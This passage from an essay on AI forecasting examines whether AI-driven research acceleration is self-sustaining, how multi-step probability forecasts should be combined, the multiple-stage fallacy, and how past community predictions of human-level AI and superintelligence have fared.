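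In the bottleneck formula, *f* is the share of the original working time that automation removes. Anthropic's 26 per cent is the share of work that AI leads, which can be much higher or lower than *f*. Using it as *f* gives a speed-up of 1.35 times, but that estimate is unreliable.

The share of work that AI leads can be higher than *f* because AI may do work that people would otherwise have skipped. For example, a team that used to run ten analyses a week might still run those ten itself, while AI runs another ninety that nobody would have bothered with before. AI then leads 90 per cent of the analyses, but *f* is zero because AI has saved the team no time. The extra analyses may be useful, but the formula doesn't measure how useful.

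Code has a similar problem. Suppose writing code takes 20 days of a 100-day project, and AI writes 80 per cent of it instantly. That saves 16 days and makes the project 1.2 times as fast. Someone who used 80 per cent as *f* would expect the project to be five times as fast. If people then spend four days checking the AI's code, the project is only 1.14 times as fast.

The share can also be too low, because AI saves time on work that people still lead. This effect seems large, judging by Anthropic's own numbers. In April 2026, when AI led only a small share of the work, staff who answered a survey for the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. By the formula, a fourfold gain requires *f* to be 75 per cent, while an *f* of 1 per cent would give a gain of only 1 per cent. The staff probably overestimated their gain,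 but are unlikely to have done so by enough to explain the difference.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether a small improvement in AI would speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating, without any increase in researchers or computing power. This is a more useful question than how much work AI does.

They followed one improvement around the loop, starting with a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computation needed for training by about 1 per cent. They estimated that this gain raises AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points. The more capable AI is a slightly better researcher, which increases the company's research effort. Research effort and efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year, so they assumed that 1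 per cent more effort brings 1 per cent more efficiency.

For the loop to sustain itself, then, 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent for each full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

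They estimated the actual figure by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. On these numbers, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of less than 0.6 per cent, so the loop does not sustain itself. Efficiency can keep improving, but its growth rate would fall if people stopped adding researchers and computers.

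The real return was probably lower than 9 per cent. The fourfold figure covers only the work people do, and research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour counted for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would multiply the total by only 1.6, or 3 per cent a point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that efficiency triples every year, but they also listed a 2026 estimate of a tenfold improvement. With the tenfold estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a return of 9 per cent would be above it. They acknowledged that research effort had probably also been growing faster recently, which would push the threshold back up.

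An average over eighteen months can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain is still 9 per cent per point, but productivity rose 6 per cent per point in the early stretch and 19 per cent per point in the recent one. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation therefore can't tell us much about 2027, though it does give good reason to doubt that such an acceleration had begun by mid-2026.

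Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also concluded that the gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. They were more interested in what would happen after full automation, when a more efficient program would let a company run more artificial researchers on the same computers. Those researchers would then find further efficiencies.

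What happens next depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculated that if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

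Limited computing power for experiments may well be another obstacle. In a separate study, Whitfill and Wu found that better software alone could not drive an explosion if the computing power needed for useful experiments rises in proportion to the size of the largest models, though nobody knows whether it does. Forecasters whom METR questioned in 2025 doubted even a much smaller acceleration. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that effective computing power (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

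The money AI earns could buy more computing power. Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, built a model with three other economists in which better AI raises income, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the strengths of different feedback loops add up. If the software loop returns 0.6 for every 1 put in and the money loop returns 0.5, neither can sustain itself alone, but together they return 1.1, which is enough to keep both going. The money loop is slower because building data centres and chip factories takes years.

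Loops can also combine across companies, which bears on the 2008 argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a field of organisations that share improvements can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. Hanson could accept this kind of intelligence explosion, since it involves no UberTool. It would also be harder to stop than Yudkowsky's version, because shutting down one laboratory might not be enough. In the model, a field can become self-amplifying before its progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, so a steep benchmark curve is poor evidence of whether a field is self-amplifying.

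Economic statistics may be an even later signal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could speed up first on narrow tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and improving algorithms, while abilities that matter more to the wider economy improve at the old pace. If those abilities then caught up quickly, the economy might go straight to doubling in a year. By Christiano's test that would be a fast takeoff, even if AI had improved gradually inside the laboratories.

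## How the steps were combined into one forecast

Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that a detailed story about the future can be unlikely even if each step is likely, because every step has to come true. But they also warned that people tend to underestimate the probability of an outcome that can come about in many different ways, and they thought the intelligence explosion was such an outcome.

Both warnings apply to their forecast. Reaching human-level AI is *disjunctive*, because researchers might get there by any of several routes, but the forecast as a whole comes true only if human-level AI is built and superintelligence follows, which makes it *conjunctive*.

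### Several routes, then a second step

Suppose there are three ways to build human-level AI this century: copying a brain, training very large neural networks, and writing a program from a theory of intelligence. If each has a 30 per cent chance of working and the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 66 per cent.

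If one thing decides all three, such as whether chips keep getting cheaper, then they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 30 per cent. At the other extreme, if no more than one route can ever work, the chances simply add up to 90 per cent. The second step still has to be multiplied in, and here it has a made-up chance of 60 per cent:

| How the three routes are related | Human-level AI | Both steps |
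|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 30% | 18% |
| They are independent | 66% | 39% |
| Only one can succeed | 90% | 54% |

The routes to AI probably fall somewhere between the first two rows. A world war or a strict ban would set back all of them, but neuroscientists could fail to map a brain without affecting work on neural networks.

Long lists of routes can also mislead. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called TFD pointed out that small exaggerations add up. If ten routes exclude each other and each has a 5 per cent chance, the total is 50 per cent, but someone who puts each route at 8 per cent gets 80 per cent. TFD added that people rarely do this sum and just call their case disjunctive, which hides the exaggeration. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not give a probability for each of their routes, so readers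 can't check whether they made this mistake.

### Multiplying the survey answers

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median estimates across all respondents were a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI (their HLMI) by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Multiplying the two gives at least a 37.5 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2070. The most cited authors gave 50 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent within thirty years, which gives at least 25 per cent by 2080.

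These are minimum figures because they leave out cases in which human-level AI arrives later but superintelligence follows sooner, such as human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence in 2065. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask about every interval, but a reader can fill the gaps by drawing straight lines between the medians. For all respondents, the chance of human-level AI then rises evenly from 50 per cent in 2040 to 90 per cent in 2075, and the chance of superintelligence rises from 10 per cent after two years to 75 per cent after thirty. Including the omitted cases adds about 14 percentage points, for a total of about 51 per cent by 2070. The same method gives about 39 per cent by 2080 for the most cited authors.

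Müller and Bostrom summed up their results by writing that experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades". That is roughly right for the whole sample, if even odds count as likely, but too strong for the most cited authors.

The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- **No disaster stops research.** Respondents took this for granted in the question about human-level AI. If a reader gives it a 90 per cent chance of holding, 37.5 per cent falls to about 34.
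- **The date of human-level AI makes no difference to what follows.** Respondents gave one set of answers about superintelligence, whether human-level AI came in 2025 or 2225.
- **"Superintelligence" means what the survey described.** This is an easier test than Bostrom's own definition.

A further problem is that multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median person's forecast. Take three people whose chances for the first step are 10, 50 and 90 per cent. For the second step, their answers are 50, 75 and 100 per cent, but it matters who gave which:

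| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Second step, case 1 | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both steps, case 1 | 7.5% | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| Second step, case 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Both steps, case 2 | 5% | 50% | 67.5% | 50% |

The medians for the separate steps are the same in both cases and multiply to 37.5 per cent, but the median forecast for both steps together is 25 per cent in one case and 50 per cent in the other. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymous raw answers online, so anyone could multiply each respondent's answers individually. They also stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions. The 37.5 per cent is best read as a rough description of what the respondents thought in 2012 and 2013.

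### The Uncertain Future

A few years earlier, members of the Singularity Institute had built The Uncertain Future, a web application that let people combine their own estimates. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They complained that the best-known futurists each described a single future, and that people become too confident in a future they can easily picture.

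The tool asked users for separate estimates of the things that might affect when AI arrives. These included:

- whether human-level AI is possible at all
- how long Moore's law will last
- how much computation it takes to model a brain
- how likely a nuclear war or other major disaster is
- whether people will find ways to make scientists more intelligent, for example by selecting embryos over several generations in a laboratory

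Next to each question, users could see what relevant experts thought, so someone who knew about computers but not about nuclear war could use an expert's estimate for nuclear war. The program then combined the answers in a Bayes net, a model in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it, to produce probabilities for many possible futures. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users' answers gave less than half of the total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one.

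Most of the questions used a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value by the same amount. Suppose a user's middle estimate for the brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second, and they think they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A log-normal distribution then puts about 68 per cent of the probability between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. An ordinary bell curve wide enough to reach 10¹⁸ would put a lot of probability below zero, even though a computer's speed can't be negative.

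The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives another reason for the choice. Multiplying many independent random factors produces a log-normal curve, just as adding many independent random amounts produces an ordinary bell curve. Technological estimates are often products of this kind, such as the number of neurons times the connections per neuron times the signals per second.

For questions about years, the program counted from 1950. If a user's middle estimate for a technology was 2030, which is 80 years after 1950, the model gave the same probability to a date before 2014 (80 ÷ 1.25 = 64 years) as to a date after 2050 (80 × 1.25 = 100 years). The range therefore extends further after the middle estimate than before it, which suits technologies that might take far longer than anyone expects.

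Critics objected that users could change the model's numbers but not its structure, which Rayhawk and colleagues had fixed in advance. Someone who thought the model left out an important cause could not add it. This limitation matters most when the result is extreme. If the program gives AI a 99 per cent chance, a user should accept that figure only if they are certain the model is right. Someone who gives the model an 80 per cent chance of being right, and would otherwise give AI a 50 per cent chance, should put the chance at 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 50, or about 89 per cent.

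The designers also admitted that the model wrongly treated all of a user's uncertainties as independent. If neuroscientists discovered that an emulation had to copy every neuron, it would need both more computing power and better brain scanning, so both estimates should rise together. A user might also be too optimistic about technology in general and enter every date too early. When errors go in the same direction, very early and very late dates are both more likely than the program showed.

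The program also covered only the first step. A run stopped when it reached human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070. The Uncertain Future explained that its designers expected AI to transform the world, partly because of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. But the program didn't have users enter a probability for this second step, so they had to multiply it in themselves.

### Why a late first step may mean a fast second one

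The second step may depend on when the first one happens. The best-known reason is a computing overhang, which Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If hardware limits AI progress, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as anyone can afford to run it, so there will be few copies and they will be slow. If software is the limit, hardware will keep getting cheaper until the software is ready, and the AI can then run in large numbers or at high speed from the start.

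Suppose that running a program as capable as a human researcher would cost $1 million a year in 2030, and that this cost halves every two years. If someone writes the program in 2030, a laboratory with a budget of $100 million a year can run 100 copies. If nobody writes it until 2050, the cost will have halved ten times, and the same budget will pay for 102,400 copies.

A forecaster who thinks the chance of superintelligence soon after human-level AI depends on when human-level AI arrives should use a separate probability for each arrival period. Suppose human-level AI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving early and a 30 per cent chance of arriving late, and the chance that superintelligence follows within ten years is 50 per cent in the early case and 80 per cent in the late one. The chance of both steps is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, or 44 per cent. Using 50 per cent in both cases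 would give 35 per cent.

A delay could also mean a slower takeoff. If researchers take until 2050 to find the software, that suggests AI research is hard, and the next improvements may be hard for machines too. A large supply of cheap computers helps only if the work can be divided among many copies of the AI. So the overhang is a good reason to treat the steps as linked, but it doesn't prove that a late start would mean a faster takeoff.

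Neural networks can produce an overhang even if the software isn't late. Training one takes far more computation than running one copy of it, and the developer still has the computers when training ends. The smallest biological anchor in Cotra's report puts training at about 10²⁸ operations, and she assumed that the finished system would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second. By these rough figures, a computer centre that could do the training in 100 days could then run more than 100,000 copies, if it had enough memory. The first company to train such a system would have a large artificial workforce at once, whether that happened in 2030 or 2050.

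### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing a forecast into steps also lets people make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky called this the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" in a March 2016 Facebook post about the American presidential election.

His main example was the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplied together, these make 1.6 per cent, which Silver rounded to 2. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put the chance at 74 per cent.

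Yudkowsky thought that forecasts like this usually go wrong in three ways. First, people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he looked in August, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Even people who know this rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it would.

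Another mistake is to overlook ways around a stage. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump never had to win Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already collected enough delegates.

Finally, people like to give probabilities near the middle of the range, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. This makes little difference with one stage and a great deal with five:

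| Chance of each stage | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |

Someone who cautiously gives each stage 80 per cent, when the evidence supports 95, makes a likely outcome look unlikely once enough stages are multiplied together. A sceptic can also lower the figure just by adding more stages. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

He had also singled out a blog post on cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), who wrote the post, answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman had used conditional probabilities, as a footnote in his post explained, and he saw only one plausible route from freezing to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided how high the chance must be for him to sign up before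 he calculated it. He accepted that it is hard to imagine oneself properly surprised. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will get through each stage of a sale, and that multiplying these estimates works much better than guessing the total.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum were divided. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting team, routinely broke questions into stages. Another defended Yudkowsky, pointing out that Kaufman's figures gave the early stages of cryonics only about a 3 per cent chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nearly all the later stages look easier too. Kaufman would have had to adjust dozens of estimates for possibilities like that.

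Multiplying is a valid way to combine stages, since the chance of A, B and C all happening is exactly P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). The mistakes Yudkowsky described are all in what people put into the formula, and calling the whole method a fallacy makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. People can also fail to multiply when they should. If ten unconnected locks each open nine times out of ten, for example, the chance of opening all of them is only 35 per cent. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) suggested that Yudkowsky's analysis might help to explain this failure. In ordinary life, success at one stage is often good evidence of success at the next, so people may assume that it is even when the stages are unconnected.

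The early community's forecast has just two steps, which leaves little room for these errors. Later estimates of the danger from AI had more steps. The best known, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2021, multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070, which he later raised to about 10 per cent. An average probability of 61 per cent per step gives the lower figure and 68 per cent gives the higher one, and few people could say with confidence which average is closer to the truth.

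*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a Future Fund contest, used similar steps to estimate the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, given that someone builds human-level AI. It used a survey of 42 people. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gave 18.7 per cent, fairly close to the 23.2 per cent they gave on average when asked about the outcome directly.

The author then used a computer to pick one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers, 5,000 times over. A single low answer makes the product much smaller, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent give about 1.3 per cent, and a sixth step at 100 per cent leaves that unchanged. About half of the simulated results were below 3 per cent, and their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of all the results multiplied together)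 was about 1.6 per cent.

The spread is informative, but 1.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 36 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary average, 18.5 per cent, while the geometric mean is only 6 per cent. The author conceded that people could dispute whether 1.6 per cent represented fair betting odds. Drawing each answer from a different person also removes any correlation between the steps, as does multiplying Müller and Bostrom's medians.

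### From a probability to a decision

The community wanted a combined forecast mainly to decide whether to act on it. Müller and Bostrom argued that if superintelligence may come in a few decades and may be bad, that is reason enough to study its effects now. Rayhawk and colleagues set an even lower threshold. They thought careful modelling was justified if there was any non-negligible chance that human-level AI would come this century and change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

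The Uncertain Future told its users not to raise their probability of a disaster just to be safe. Someone who worries about an unlikely disaster should give it more weight when deciding what to do, but still state their honest estimate of its chance.

It is harder to decide whether a forecast justifies giving money to a particular group. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about this in a phone call and six weeks of emails, which they agreed to publish. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, defended the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that its work was useful. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also joined the call.

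Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who would rather try an uncertain cure than do nothing. He gave human-level AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, and thought there was no time to wait with an irreversible event of that size.

Karnofsky replied that the 10 per cent did not sound unreasonable and wasn't a key point of disagreement. He objected that people would first build many powerful but narrower AI systems. Somebody using those tools could then redo the institute's research far more quickly, so work done in 2011 would be wasted. He likened doing the research that early to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Amodei had a broader doubt, suspecting that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to whatever happened.

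Karnofsky also thought that the first human-level AI would probably resemble Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn restated this as the claim that the first such AI would only give advice, *and* it would have no harmful side effects, *and* nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. He understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 per cent sure of all three together, which would require about 99.7 per cent confidence in each, on average. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10 per cent, simply because it had "too many ANDs".

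Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position, and that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like a long string of conditions. He thought it was the institute's usefulness that depended on many questionable things all being true. Both men had a point, because denying a claim joined by "and" produces one joined by "or". If the institute's work matters only when A, B and C all hold, then it is wasted when A, B or C fails. Counting the ANDs in an opponent's view therefore can't settle the disagreement without estimates of how likely each part is and how the parts are linked.

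They disagreed mostly about whether work done now would still help when human-level AI arrived, which neither step of the forecast includes. Two donors might both give the forecast a 40 per cent chance, but one thinks today's research has a 50 per cent chance of mattering if the forecast comes true, and the other thinks it has a 1 per cent chance. The first then sees a 20 per cent chance that a donation does some good, and the second sees 0.4 per cent. Even if the second donor became certain of the forecast, the chance of a donation doing some good would rise only to 1 per cent.

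## The dates the community gave and how they have fared

Several of the people who argued for the forecast also attached years to it. Chalmers listed four such dates in 2010 and added his own estimate. The table gives those five and three others:

| Forecaster | What was to arrive | When | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Failed |
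| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity | By 2021 | Failed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | Surprising before 2040, over 50% by 2100 | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Open |
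| Muehlhauser, 2016 | HLMI | Not within 10 years, and a 70% chance of 10 to 120 years | First part correct, second part open |

Good's missed forecast counts against him less than Yudkowsky's does, because Good wrote only "more probable than not", which allows for an almost even chance of being wrong. Yudkowsky had disowned his date, and the hardware argument behind it, long before 2021.

Chalmers expected a later date than Yudkowsky or Kurzweil for two reasons. He thought software was the biggest obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide. Kurzweil's date also relied on emulating a whole brain, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic.

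Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave his dates in an interview with Alexander Kruel, assuming no catastrophe would intervene. Kruel put similar questions to other researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* reports median answers of 2025, 2035 and 2070 from 37 of his interviews, so Legg expected AI sooner than most of the people Kruel asked.

Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that he could "confidently predict" there would be no HLMI within ten years. He was right by his own definition, which includes physical jobs. But this was an easy prediction to get right, since it was consistent with expecting HLMI in either 2027 or 2500.

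Other claims have dates but are nearly impossible to check. Vinge wrote that people would have the *means* to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Nobody had created it by then, but a defender could say that the means existed and had not yet been put together. Chalmers's formal argument allows centuries, so nobody alive today will see it fail. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test is easier to check because they wrote down rules for judging it, which will produce a winner.

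Lists of dates can also misrepresent the people on them. A LessWrong commenter complained that one popular list had Bostrom predicting a singularity in 2004, when he had spread his probability across the whole century and beyond.

### Two exchanges on LessWrong

In November 2009, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* collected LessWrong readers' questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. One reader asked how soon someone might develop general AI that was not "Friendly", the community's word for AI that is safe and good for people. Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, replied that he put the probability at slightly less than 10 per cent by 2030 and slightly more than 85 per cent by 2080, if civilisation carried on much as before. A straight line between those two points reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

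Vassar's colleagues did not all share his dates. In January 2013, Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky discovered how far apart their own dates were while commenting on ahartell's post *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013). Shulman's median was near the end of the century. Yudkowsky told him, "You're the first halfway-sane person I've ever heard put the median at 2100." He called this "enormously optimistic", because he expected AI to be a disaster by default and a late date would leave more time to prepare. If he believed it, he wrote, he would put nearly all his time and money into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches people to reason better.

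Shulman gave several reasons:

- Sixty years of AI research had benefited from rapidly improving hardware, which would probably slow down as chip features approached the size of atoms.
- Software for games, speech, vision and navigation was not improving much faster than before. At that rate, it would take decades to match people even at many narrow tasks.
- The people who expected general AI before the middle of the century mostly belonged to groups that attract enthusiasts.
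- Genetic enhancement might produce better scientists, but slowly. If the methods took 10 to 20 years to develop and another 10 to come into wide use, the children would still need about 20 more years to grow up and start work.

Yudkowsky answered by imagining that general AI arrived in 2120 without any great catastrophe first. He would then conclude that Moore's law had almost stopped by about 2033, that academic AI research had stagnated, and that machine learning had levelled off or never led to general AI. He would also conclude that Anders Sandberg was wrong about basically everything to do with uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer by emulating its brain. A reader asked whether AI would really come early if just one item on this list proved false. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky was listing what he would infer from a late date, not conditions that all had to hold.

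When a colleague asked Shulman for an exact median, he gave 2083, the average of his last few answers. Yudkowsky gave about 2035 and said they both had very wide ranges. When a reader asked how he had calculated 2035, Yudkowsky suggested saying only that he and Shulman were 45 years apart, and called trying to time the intelligence explosion "a huge distraction". The reader replied that he had used the date to divide resources between two organisations, so the calculation was worth making explicit.

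So far, events fit Yudkowsky's date better. Machine learning did not level off, and companies made up for slower improvement in chips by buying far more of them. But neither date has arrived, and a median forecast leaves a 50 per cent chance of a later date.

The exchange is unusually informative because Shulman gave specific reasons for his late date and Yudkowsky listed what he would conclude if AI did come late. Muehlhauser later found that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to identify the number on which the two disagreed. Even when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, they rarely changed their date. He suspected that the reasons people gave, including his own, might have little to do with their dates.

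### What LessWrong readers expected

Shulman's date would not have surprised LessWrong's readers. The site's 2009 survey asked for the year of the singularity, and the median answer was 2067. In the 2011 survey, which 1,090 people took, the median was 2080. A quarter of those who answered the question chose 2050 or earlier, and a quarter chose 2150 or later. The mean was useless because a few people entered enormous numbers.

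Half of the respondents in 2011 were 25 or younger. One reader calculated that a 25-year-old could expect to live until about 2061, 19 years before the median date. So most of these readers were not predicting that the singularity would arrive just in time to save them, unless they also expected medicine to extend their lives.

The wording makes the medians hard to interpret. A respondent might name the year by which they thought a singularity had a 50 per cent chance of having happened, or they might assume that one happens eventually and name the year it is equally likely to come before or after. Suppose someone gives a singularity a 60 per cent chance of ever happening, spread evenly from 2011 to 2111. They would answer about 2094 under the first reading and 2061 under the second. Someone who gives it less than a 50 per cent chance of ever happening could not give a date under the first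 reading. A later survey told respondents to assume that the singularity happens.

### What could count against a forecast of 10 per cent

We will soon know whether general AI has arrived by 2030, but neither outcome can refute Vassar's forecast, which rounds up to 10 per cent. If it arrives in 2029, he could still have been right to give it one chance in ten, because events that unlikely sometimes happen. If it doesn't arrive, that is what he expected, but so did anyone who gave it 1 or 40 per cent.

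The outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Vassar gave AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and another forecaster might have given it 40. If AI has not arrived by then, the result favours Vassar by 1.5 to 1, because he gave that outcome 90 per cent and the other forecaster gave it 60. If AI has arrived, the result favours the other forecaster by 4 to 1. Neither ratio is large enough to settle who is the better forecaster.

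An extreme forecast risks being more badly wrong. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2032 well below 1 in 5,000. If AGI does arrive by then, someone who said 10 per cent will have given that outcome more than 500 times the probability this user did.

Many forecasts can test a forecaster much better than one can. If someone makes a hundred unrelated predictions at 10 per cent each, about ten should come true, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 16. If thirty come true, the person's 10 per cent estimates were too low.

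If a hundred people each give AI a 10 per cent chance by 2030, their forecasts don't provide that test, because a single event decides them all. The same is true of the 65 published predictions in the dataset that AI Impacts revised. Those predictions are not independent opinions either. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts AI Impacts had charted came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and Kruel's interviews.

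Forecasts of many different events are more useful. The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about 32 milestones, so Asterisk could compare the forecasts that were too early with those that were too late, and conclude that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". The milestones are not fully independent, though, since one improvement in language models can bring several of them at once.

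### Forecasts made in 2026

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. On 26 July 2026, the combined forecasts were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first "general" one. Well over a thousand people had answered each question.

For the weaker test, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two written tests, and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from 1984. The stronger one includes a harder Turing test and requires the system to assemble a model car. Neither requires it to do anyone's job. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, which requires AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, is much harder in that respect:

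| Forecasters | Test | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

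The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, and its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, chance of arriving by 2050, and would reach even odds some time after that.

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The scenario describes one possible future in detail, so its dates are not directly comparable with a panel's median forecast. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) of the same group estimated that the length of tasks AI can do, measured by the time they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. To get a date for human-level AI from this trend, a forecaster must also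 decide what task length counts as human-level.

Legg's 2028, Kurzweil's 2030 and Yudkowsky's 2035 are close to the Metaculus dates. The LessWrong survey's 2080 and Shulman's 2083 are later than every date in the table, but those two dates were for a singularity or a disaster, which might come well after human-level AI. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, a view that could still be consistent with the forecasts of the institute's experts.

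Later members of the community have more carefully separated the arrival of AGI from the arrival of superintelligence. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. He separately forecasts the gap between AGI and superintelligence, which he defines as an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories.

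A forecaster can seem inconsistent when readers mistake which period a forecast covers. Christiano once guessed that there was about a 15 per cent chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. This surprised a reader, because Christiano had also written that transformative AI was more likely to be years away than decades. He explained that he had been counting from the point when AI has a large effect on the world, such as a 10 per cent rise in GDP, to the point when it transforms the world.

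### The expected route and the actual one

The community expected human-level AI to come from copying a brain, a program designed by hand, or a program that rewrote its own code. In the 2009 thread, Vassar said methods inspired by the brain would tend to come later than others but were more likely overall. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected uploads before 2100, and Shulman cited a simulation by Sandberg whose dates for uploading centred on about 2075.

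Kaj Sotala, another commenter in the 2013 thread, thought brain implants might lead to AI. Researchers had already built devices that replaced parts of a rat's brain. If such implants became routine, he suggested, they could also record the activity around them and help scientists understand how the rest of the brain works. Scientists might upload a cat, learn its brain's algorithms and build better versions of them.

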